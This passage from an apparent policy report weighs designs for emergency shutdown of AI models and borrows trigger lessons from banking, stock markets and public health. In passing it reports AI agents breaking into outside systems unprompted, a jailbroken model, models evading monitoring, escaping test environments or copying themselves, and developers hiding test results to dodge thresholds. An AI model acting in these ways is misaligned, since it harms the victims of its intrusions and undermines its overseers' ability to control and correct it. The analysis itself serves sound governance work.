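In California the order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Under these rules an official can keep a model off by not answering, which is tolerable for a week but much less so when the order has no time limit.

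The last step is an inquiry. California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every shutdown and update the state's safety guidance. The Kill Switch Act requires only that the Secretary who ordered the shutdown report to Congress, with no deadline. An inquiry should determine whether the halt was necessary, which the Secretary who ordered it is badly placed to judge.

### Five designs, one of them law

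Only the EU has put a purpose-built power to restrict general-purpose models into law.

| Design | Status in early December 2026 | What officials must find | Who orders the halt | When a court comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; enforceable since August 2026 | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, after an evaluation | European Commission | Afterwards, if the developer sues |
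| California, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendation to the legislature | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | State officials | Afterwards; the order applies meanwhile |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, shared with members of Congress | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three named sources | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before the halt |
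| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Afterwards, within 60 days |
| UK House of Lords amendments | Proposed; the government opposes them | Catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life | Secretary of State | Afterwards, through ordinary judicial review |

The European power is not well suited to emergencies. The Commission normally evaluates a model before restricting it. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding commitments instead of imposing measures. If the developer ignores a measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure is careful and gives the developer several chances to fix the problem, but the Act sets no deadline for completing it. A model that was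 attacking computer networks could do a lot of damage during the dialogue.

California's proposal has the best political prospects of the American proposals. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra as promising to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Representative Ted Lieu wants the House to pass his Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends in January. If it does not, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus.

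Britain seems the least likely to act soon. Members of the House of Lords proposed the shutdown power in amendments to a cybersecurity bill, describing it as a last resort that could extend to closing data centres. According to an analysis on Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office rejected the proposal, saying that the country cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. A private member's bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced in September would go further by banning superintelligence, but the ban would be permanent and would not depend on declaring an emergency.

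Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage. These regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and within 30 days in any case. An emergency power over AI would be easier to accept with limits like these than without any.

### The argument over extraordinary intervention

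The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the view that AI is a normal technology, at least for jobs, because employment and growth have so far looked ordinary, but he disagrees about its dangers. He argues that new general-purpose technologies tend to bring risks that past experience does not predict, and that AI is worse because its developers do not know in advance what their models will be able to do. He thinks this may force governments to adopt "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products and services".

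Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens someone other than the person who would cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. They say an intervention needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

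They think such measures impose heavy burdens and achieve little. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can get. A government that wanted to keep a capability out of reach would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models, then on access to hosted ones, and perhaps on where researchers may travel. It would also face the same demand with the next powerful technology.

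Some good historical examples support Kapoor and Narayanan. American officials once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, because they feared it would help criminals. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Free automated tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have gained a great deal from them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers briefly had the advantage when computer worms first spread, and that government action might have reduced the harm. The older tools also needed people to carry out the attacks, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face themselves.

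The Fable 5 suspension has all three features that Kapoor and Narayanan warn about. Commerce acted on anticipated harm, burdened Anthropic and its customers instead of any attacker, and issued an executive directive without a hearing. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote when the June order was still a rumour, so the suspension supports their prediction that executive control over models would grow.

A well-designed emergency law does much better on their own test, because a legislature would have approved it in advance and courts could review each order. It would still be precautionary, but an imminent threat is easier to demonstrate than a distant one. Their point about burdening the wrong party is also weaker when a model acts against its developer's wishes. If a company's agents are attacking a bank, the company is responsible, and nobody else can switch the agents off. Better defences at the bank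 would also help, but they would not justify leaving the agents running.

Their concern about escalation is harder to dismiss. They ask supporters of intervention where they would stop, and the California proposal suggests why that question matters. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the governor's announcement combines the shutdown power with a power to cap the use of AI to design new AI. The second power might be justified, but it would restrict research and could last for years, so legislators should debate it separately and give it its own conditions.

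If, as Thompson argues, the worst dangers are ones that nobody foresaw, Anthropic's draft could leave officials powerless, because it recognises only three sources of danger. A vaguer law would cover more dangers but give officials more room for error. One solution would be to let an order on unlisted grounds last only a few days unless a judge extends it.

His argument gives less support to broad restrictions before a model's release. Officials cannot show compelling evidence of a danger that even the developer does not know about, so this kind of uncertainty is a better reason to watch closely and react quickly than to ban products in advance. It also supports the spending on hospitals, power grids and laboratories that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, because such defences do not depend on guessing the source of an attack. They admit that Washington has done little of this, and think this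 failure makes extraordinary measures tempting.

### Whether emergencies end

The United States has tried before to make emergency powers temporary. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest declared in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Originally, Congress could end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's agreement.

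The Supreme Court removed that last safeguard in 1983, when it ruled out such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*. Since 1985, a resolution to end an emergency has needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, with 59 senators in favour. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

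The first emergency declared under the Act, which President Carter announced in November 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis, was still in force more than 45 years later. In 2025, more than 40 emergencies were in force. Their survival shows that an annual expiry date achieves little if the person who holds the power can renew the emergency with a signature. It does not prove abuse, since many of the emergencies support sanctions that most members of Congress probably want to keep.

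Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a stronger limit in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism. A president could act alone for a week or two. After that, a simple majority of Congress could continue the emergency for two months, 60% could extend it for another two, 70% for two more, and every later extension would need 80%. The longer an emergency lasted, the smaller the minority that could end it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a majority of the National Assembly can approve the first extension but later ones need 60%.

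In the next US Senate, the Democrats' 56 seats would be enough to win Ackerman's first vote but four short of the number needed for his second. Any emergency lasting more than a few months would therefore need support from both parties. This is a much better safeguard than the National Emergencies Act because an emergency continues only if a growing coalition votes for it.

Ackerman's rising majorities do not fit a halt on a single model quite as well. He expected the panic after an attack to fade, but a model that can design a pathogen is just as dangerous six months later. By then, 21 senators could force the model's return. Congress is also poorly suited to judging technical evidence about one company's product. Rising majorities would suit a broad emergency measure, such as a halt to all training above a certain size. A judge could handle orders against individual models and demand stronger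 evidence at each renewal.

The state should also have to show at each renewal that the halt still does some good. Maldonado thinks that before officials restrict an American model, they should show that its dangerous capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. If they had to show this again every month or two, and if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about how quickly others catch up, most halts over a capability would end within months. A halt over misbehaviour could end once the developer had fixed the cause and an outside tester had confirmed the fix.

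None of the American bills is this strict. The California proposal comes closest, since officials would have to rescind an order once the imminent danger had passed. The Kill Switch Act has no provision for when an order ends. A company that misses the 60-day deadline for going to court has no other way under the bill to argue that its model has become safe.

### What a halt can reach

A halt works best on a hosted model, which its developer can stop everywhere with one decision, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A halt cannot recall weights that are already public or stolen. According to Al Bayan, the California proposal states that models on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and the same would be true of any copy a model made of itself.

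A halt on one company's model may therefore just move its users elsewhere. If Anthropic was right that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the suspension made nobody safer and gave people a reason to switch to systems that no American official can monitor or turn off. Maldonado calls this a gift to Chinese developers of open-weight models. But if the capability is new, a few months' delay could give defenders time to fix the software it threatens.

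Developers can easily stop internal models, which run on their own servers. Stopping these models may also matter most, because a halt before release or theft can still contain every copy. But the Kill Switch Act covers only systems that outsiders can use. California's shutdown procedures would include training runs, though officials would still depend on incident reports to learn that something had gone wrong.

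For open-weight models, an emergency order is useful only if it comes before publication. In the United States, such an order might violate the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are long lists of numbers that people can run but hardly anyone can read, so the government would have a stronger argument than it had in *Junger*, but it might still lose.

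## How triggers have performed in banking, stock markets and public health

Nobody can yet say how officials would use a power to halt an AI model, because triggers in AI law have almost no track record. Banks, stock markets and health authorities have used triggers for years, and some have been tested in a crisis.

| Trigger | Indicator | Threshold | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
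| Prompt corrective action for US banks | Ratios of capital to assets | Several steps, ending when tangible equity falls to 2% of assets | From a plan to raise capital up to closure | Mostly automatic |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Gap between private credit and its trend | 2 to 10 percentage points of GDP | Banks hold up to 2.5% more capital | National authorities, guided by a formula |
| US trading halts | One-day fall in the S&P 500 share index | 7%, 13% and 20% | A 15-minute halt at the first two, closure for the day at the third | Automatic |
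| China's trading halts, January 2016 | One-day fall in the CSI 300 share index | 5% and 7% | A 15-minute halt, then closure for the day | Automatic |
| World Health Organization (WHO) emergency | No number | An extraordinary event that may spread between countries and need a joint response | Non-binding advice to governments | The WHO's director-general, advised by a committee |

### Bank capital as a late indicator

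A bank's capital is what its owners would have left after the bank paid all its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Many American savings banks failed in the 1980s, and critics blamed regulators for acting too late. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital and requires harsher measures as the category gets lower. An undercapitalised bank must produce a plan to raise more capital. If its tangible equity, the most solid part of its capital, falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally close it within 90 days. The aim is to close a bank while it can still repay its customers, so that the federal deposit insurance fund loses little or nothing.

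The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first hard test of the banking triggers. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, counted 569 banks that fell into the three lowest capital categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The other 299 survived or closed without failing, but only 30 were open and out of trouble by the end of that period. Another 25 banks failed without reaching the three lowest categories.

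The typical failed bank that had gone through the process cost the fund 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for banks that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that the process was associated with losses one to three percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

If a bank's accounts are accurate, closing it while its equity is still 2% of its assets should cost the deposit insurance fund almost nothing. If the fund loses more than a quarter of the bank's assets, that suggests the accounts were badly wrong, although part of the loss is the cost of the closure itself. A bank's reported capital falls only when it records a loss, which may be long after its borrowers have stopped paying.

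Other indicators gave earlier warning. Banks with many unpaid loans, few assets they could sell quickly, or loans concentrated in one sector were more likely to fail within a year or two. GAO combined several such measures in a statistical model. For early 2008, the model gave the banks that later failed without triggering the rule an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. GAO based its choice of indicators largely on studies published in the 1990s, which reduces the risk of hindsight bias, but the model would probably do somewhat worse in a crisis with different causes.

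Regulators already had much of this information. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on an official watch list, on average for over a year before they failed. The automatic rule took effect late, but officials could have acted earlier by downgrading a bank for unsafe practices or demanding changes to its management and lending. In many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or the automatic rule applied.

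Before Congress passed the law, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (April 1991) found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. It advised Congress to adopt tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress instead tied the mandatory measures to capital and let regulators decide most of the response to other problems. Twenty years later, GAO again recommended that regulators consider an earlier trigger.

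Regulators still found the rule useful. State officials come under heavy pressure to let a failing bank stay open, and the rule gives them authority to close it. The 90 days give possible buyers time to inspect the bank, which officials say leads to higher bids. Many banks also hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds. The comparison of losses covers only banks that failed, so it does not count any failures that this extra capital prevented.

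The speed of the crisis was also a problem. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the regulators' own inspectors general, concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, but that the sudden downturn and the rule's reliance on capital had limited its effect.

### A formula that regulators can overrule

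After the crisis, regulators also wanted a trigger for the whole banking system. When lending grows much faster than the economy, a national authority can require all banks to hold extra capital, called a countercyclical buffer. In a crisis, the authority releases the buffer so banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

The formula comes from the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), which sets an international standard. An authority first divides all credit to households and companies by GDP, then subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio. The buffer is zero if the gap is below 2 percentage points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets (assets counted more heavily the riskier they are) if it is above 10. In between, it rises in a straight line:

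buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

Suppose private credit is 156% of GDP and its trend is 150%. The gap is 6 percentage points, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have to hold another €1.25 billion of capital.

The Basel Committee chose the credit gap after comparing it with growth, share prices, house prices, bank profits and other measures. House and share prices, for example, tended to fall well before a crisis, so relying on them would have released the buffer too early. The credit gap performed best, but the committee made it only a starting point for judgement. It explained, in a passage quoted in *Crisis Aftermath*, that an automatic rule would require confidence that the indicator would never give a false signal, and that "this level of confidence will not be possible".

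National authorities have made heavy use of that freedom. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, studied European decisions from late 2014 to 2023 and found that neither the formula nor the other indicators recommended to European authorities explained the buffers they set. The buffers were explained instead by whether the authority kept a small buffer in normal times and by how the country funded its bank supervision. Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, agreed that the formula's credit gap was not crucial, but found that house prices and bad loans were. The United States had never set its buffer above zero when bankregblog published *Activating the CCyB*.

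Many countries had a negative credit gap between 2015 and 2019, so the formula gave a buffer of zero. When Covid-19 arrived, a shock that no measure of lending could have predicted, many authorities had little to release. Some have since adopted a positive buffer for normal times, which the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) permits but does not require. In the terms of the AI debate, they have added a small permanent hedge because they do not expect any indicator to predict every shock.

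The formula might have worked well in the crisis that inspired it. Döme and Sigmund estimate that European banks would have built up about €289 billion of extra capital by 2006 if authorities had followed it, more than the roughly €240 billion that EU governments later spent supporting financial institutions. This test favors the formula, because its designers chose it in 2010, after the crisis. The extra capital would also have been spread across many banks, including some that never needed help, but the estimate does suggest that ignoring a decent formula can be expensive.

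### Trading halts that calm a market or hurry it

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. A halt gives investors time to absorb news and buyers time to appear. In the crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and mostly recovered within minutes, without triggering a market-wide halt. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall and based it on the broader S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

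The new thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The index fell 7% on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The fall never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The industry was judging its own rule, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts, but the halts did not obviously make the panic worse.

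China's version lasted four trading days. On 4 January 2016, its first day, the CSI 300 index fell 5% and trading paused. Within minutes of trading resuming, the loss reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January, the index fell past both thresholds within half an hour of the market opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

A known threshold can speed up the fall it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 4% and an investor needs to sell today. She knows that another small fall will halt trading, so she sells at once instead of waiting for a better price. Other investors do the same, and their sales push the index to the threshold.

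China's design made the effect stronger. After the first halt, a further drop of only two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so anyone who needed to sell had to hurry. In the United States, the second halt is six points below the first and also lasts only 15 minutes. The Chinese index had also fallen by more than 5% in a day several times in 2015, so the first threshold was within the range of the market's recent swings.

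The fall had causes besides the rule. China's currency was weakening, investors had seen poor manufacturing figures, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. By the end of January, the index had fallen by about another tenth without any market-wide halts.

Banks can suffer a similar effect. Some critics of prompt corrective action told GAO that it may scare investors away from a troubled bank because they expect a closure to wipe out their money. The bank then finds it harder to raise the capital that would save it.

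### Two health emergencies

The WHO's director-general takes advice from a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. There is no numerical threshold, so the director-general can use judgement about an unfamiliar disease, but politics can also influence the decision.

Guinea's Ebola outbreak became public in March 2014. The WHO declared an emergency about four and a half months later, on 8 August, when countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and over 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. By June, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was already warning that it was out of control. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents showing that WHO officials had discussed a declaration that month, but worried that it might anger the affected countries, hurt their economies or interfere with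 the pilgrimage to Mecca.

The WHO moved much faster on Covid-19. It learned of the cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, when countries outside China had confirmed fewer than 100 cases. An independent panel later concluded that he could have done so about a week earlier.

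The WHO used the same criteria both times but took 30 days in one case and more than four months in the other. The diseases were different, and the WHO had probably learned from criticism over Ebola to move faster, so these two cases do not show that discretion usually causes delay. But a numerical rule would have made the 2014 delay harder to hide, because officials would have had to explain why they were ignoring the rule.

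Even a trigger that fires reasonably early can achieve little if nobody has to respond. The declaration brings only non-binding recommendations, and the panel found that many governments waited through February 2020 to see what would happen. WHO members have since agreed on a higher alert, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025, but it cannot force a government to act either.

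### Basel-style buffers for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes adapting these banking rules to AI. The rules would cover models that companies use internally, because these are often the most capable and least regulated. Companies would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government office, which would pass the reports to expert groups with prepared responses. A second part would tighten safeguards as risk rises, much as banks need more capital when they hold riskier assets.

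The main measure of risk is the product of a model's effective training compute, its autonomy and its reach, meaning how many systems and users it could affect. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level seen in the industry so far. In Mehta's worked example, a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15 scores about 3.2 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed little about the model's tools, so the regulator uses the upper ends of the estimates, 0.85 and 0.25. The score doubles to 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the model in the strictest tier.

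The regulator would also look at testing and how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. In the example, testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but these count as only 588 because most of the testers work for the company and some outsiders had limited access. The strictest tier requires 1,000 hours, so the company must isolate the model from most networks, stop it from writing to the company's software, add no users or tools, and allow an independent evaluation.

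The industry-wide trigger, the Capability Surge Index, measures how fast the combined risk scores of the leading companies are rising, and takes account of new dangerous capabilities and faster gains on standard tests. Safeguards would tighten for everyone when the index rises quickly and relax when progress slows. As with the credit gap, the regulator would have to respond to the index in public but could depart from it.

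Mehta prefers moving thresholds partly because a company can time its releases around a fixed one. He also thinks rules that visibly relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government. Such rules should appeal to sceptics who fear that any restriction will become permanent. But the danger from a capability does not disappear when progress slows, so only the extra measures added in response to a surge should relax.

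A more serious flaw is that the score measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous model. Suppose two models have the same compute and reach, with autonomy scores of 1 and 0.8. The leading company then doubles its model's autonomy without using more compute. That model's score stays at 1, because it still defines the top of the scale, while the other model's falls to 0.4. If the regulator adds the scores, the total drops from 1.8 to 1.4, so the index would show falling risk even though the leading model had become twice as autonomous. The test results might reveal the increase, but a scale fixed to the models of a particular date would avoid the problem.

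Companies could also manipulate the measures. Banks manipulated their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions, until regulators limited how far a bank's own calculation could fall below a standard one. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach, outside audits, and publication of both the company's figure and the standard one. These would help, though judging an AI agent's autonomy is harder than classifying a mortgage.

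Mehta admits that the comparison with banking has limits. Auditors cannot check an AI system's capability against a balance sheet, and no market reprices an AI company's risk every day. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody can do anything comparable after an AI system has escaped control. The plan would begin as a voluntary pilot, and the American agencies that might run it have no power to demand reports. Mehta has not tested the plan, and all the thresholds in his example are illustrative. He also acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give false assurance.

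AI "buffers" such as testing hours and network isolation also differ from a bank's buffer, which is money the bank can use after something has gone wrong. Regulators release a bank's buffer in a crisis so that it can absorb losses. Testing hours and network isolation may prevent an accident, but they can't cover the losses from one. In an AI crisis, a regulator would normally want to tighten these safeguards rather than release them.

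### What carries over to AI

The statistical methods behind these triggers carry over least well to AI. Bank regulators could compare hundreds of failed banks with healthy ones, and the designers of the countercyclical buffer had credit data from 24 countries and many past crises. AI has no comparable set of disasters, and its tests become outdated within a few years. Any threshold set for AI now would therefore rest mostly on expert judgement, even if it were written as a precise formula. Regulators could still start recording near misses, test results and security failures in a consistent form, because data that isn't collected now can't be recovered later.

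The problem of late indicators does apply to AI. Confirmed damage from an AI system, like a fall in bank capital, appears after the trouble has begun. A model that evades its monitoring or escapes a test environment is an earlier sign, like a borrower who has stopped paying. A law that waits for the damage will probably repeat the mistake Congress made in 1991 of relying on a late indicator.

Bank regulators knew about many failing banks for a year and did little, while an automatic rule based only on capital missed 25 failures. This is a good argument for an automatic minimum response that officials can strengthen or bring forward but cannot waive. It would limit the harm a timid official could do without making the indicator the only source of warning. It would also cause some false alarms, so the automatic part should be brief and cause little disruption, like a 15-minute trading halt.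 A longer restriction could then require an official's decision.

Banks get up to 12 months to prepare for a higher capital buffer, while a reduction takes effect at once. AI regulation should do the reverse, because the danger with AI usually lies in tightening safeguards too late. A company should prepare safeguards in advance and apply them immediately when the trigger fires. Relaxing them can wait until someone has checked that the danger has passed.

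The magnet effect would take a different form in AI, because there are only a few leading developers and they see their own test results first. A company that expected to cross a threshold next month might publish its model's weights this month, just as an investor sells before trading stops. It might also delay a test or hide a result. Raising requirements gradually, as the countercyclical formula does, weakens this incentive because a company just over the line faces only slightly stricter requirements. Releasing weights is all or nothing, so this gradual approach can't work there, and every model has to be tested before its weights are released, however far the previous model was from the threshold.

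## Whether triggers would fire in time

A well-designed trigger can still fail, because AI models may improve faster than officials can respond. The response lag between crossing the threshold and starting the protection consists of waiting for the next measurement, assessing the result, deciding what to do, and putting the response in place.

### What a lag costs

Suppose a law requires tests every three months. Testers need another three months to reach a conclusion, the regulator has two weeks to decide, and the developer needs six months to secure its weights. If a model crosses the threshold the day after a test, its weights won't be secure until about a year later. The average wait for the next test is six weeks rather than three months, but a law has to allow for the worst case.

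Meanwhile the models keep improving. If capability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during a lag of L months. With a 12-month lag, that is 8-fold if T is four months and about 3.3-fold if T is seven. Suppose danger begins when models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. For the response to arrive in time, the trigger must fire at or below

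threshold = 160 / 2^(L/T) hours.

The highest safe threshold is therefore 20 hours in the first case and 49 in the second. The table gives the threshold for other lags.

| Response lag | T = 7 months | T = 4 months | T = 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119 hours | 95 hours | 57 hours |
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours | 2 minutes |

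If a legislature overestimates T, protection can arrive too late. A legislature that assumed T was seven months would set the threshold at 49 hours. If T were actually four months, models would reach the danger level less than seven months after the trigger fired, and would be completing tasks of almost 400 hours by the time protection arrived.

The 160-hour figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Time horizons, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), are also only loosely linked to danger. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of fixed size, as temperature does, so a step from 20 hours to 40 may be a large or a small change in what a model can do. The formula works for any indicator that grows steadily, but lawmakers would have to estimate both T and the danger level for the one they chose.

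T may also shrink, since AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. A year then contains just over four doublings instead of three, so growth is about 17-fold and the safe threshold falls from 20 hours to about 9. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will steepen in this way, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

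### How fast capability is growing

METR first estimated that AI time horizons were doubling every seven months. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cut their own doubling-time estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

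These figures seem fairly reliable as estimates of speed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a four-month doubling time, that is nearly five months of progress. So a regulator may have a good estimate of how fast models are improving but still be unsure how close they are to the threshold.

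The current dispute is whether progress has sped up again. The strongest evidence that it has comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

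The AI Futures Project reacted within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now think that AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

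Progress looks steadier in public models. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam offers a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. By that rule, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points is one every 3.7 months. Epoch AI does find that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, but the public record since then gives little sign that T has moved far from four months.

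Both findings can be true. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models can argue there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are added. Naam offers less alarming explanations. He says Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain. METR acknowledges that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

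Naam's main evidence is how AI performs on real work inside the companies. He estimates that its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 80% success, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from test scores gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the OpenAI horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied.

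The same company's data suggest faster progress at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, doubling the task length lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points. A gain of 22 or 23 points is therefore roughly equivalent to the length of task that agents can complete at a given success rate doubling twice in seven months, or once every three and a half months. This estimate is rough, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. But if it is about right, models' ability to succeed occasionally is improving faster than their reliability. The difference matters for choosing a threshold, because a company that wants to replace an engineer needs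 reliability, while an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success.

METR's newest measurements are also mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

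Four months is the best-supported value of T for public models. The evidence for a value closer to two months comes from one company's internal data, most of which outsiders can't check, but legislatures should still take it seriously. A sensible law would be designed for a T of four months and still do some good if T turned out to be two.

### Lags on the record

Recent events give an idea of how long each stage takes. The last column converts each delay into doublings, assuming a constant doubling time of four months, although progress was slower in 2021.

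| Stage | From | To | Delay | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI's agents finish their attack on Hugging Face, 13 July 2026 | OpenAI traces it to its own agents, 20 July | 1 week | Under 0.1 |
| Detection | Anthropic's models begin breaching outside organisations in tests, April 2026 | Anthropic discloses it, 30 July | 3 to 4 months | Up to 1 |
| Detection | An AI agent accesses an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | The government receives a report, September | About 3 months | About 0.75 |
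| Assessment | METR starts work at Anthropic, 12 August 2026 | METR publishes its findings, 5 November | 12 weeks | 0.7 |
| Decision | METR tests an early Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | President Trump's executive order, early June | 2 to 3 months | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Legislation | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 15 months | Almost 4 |
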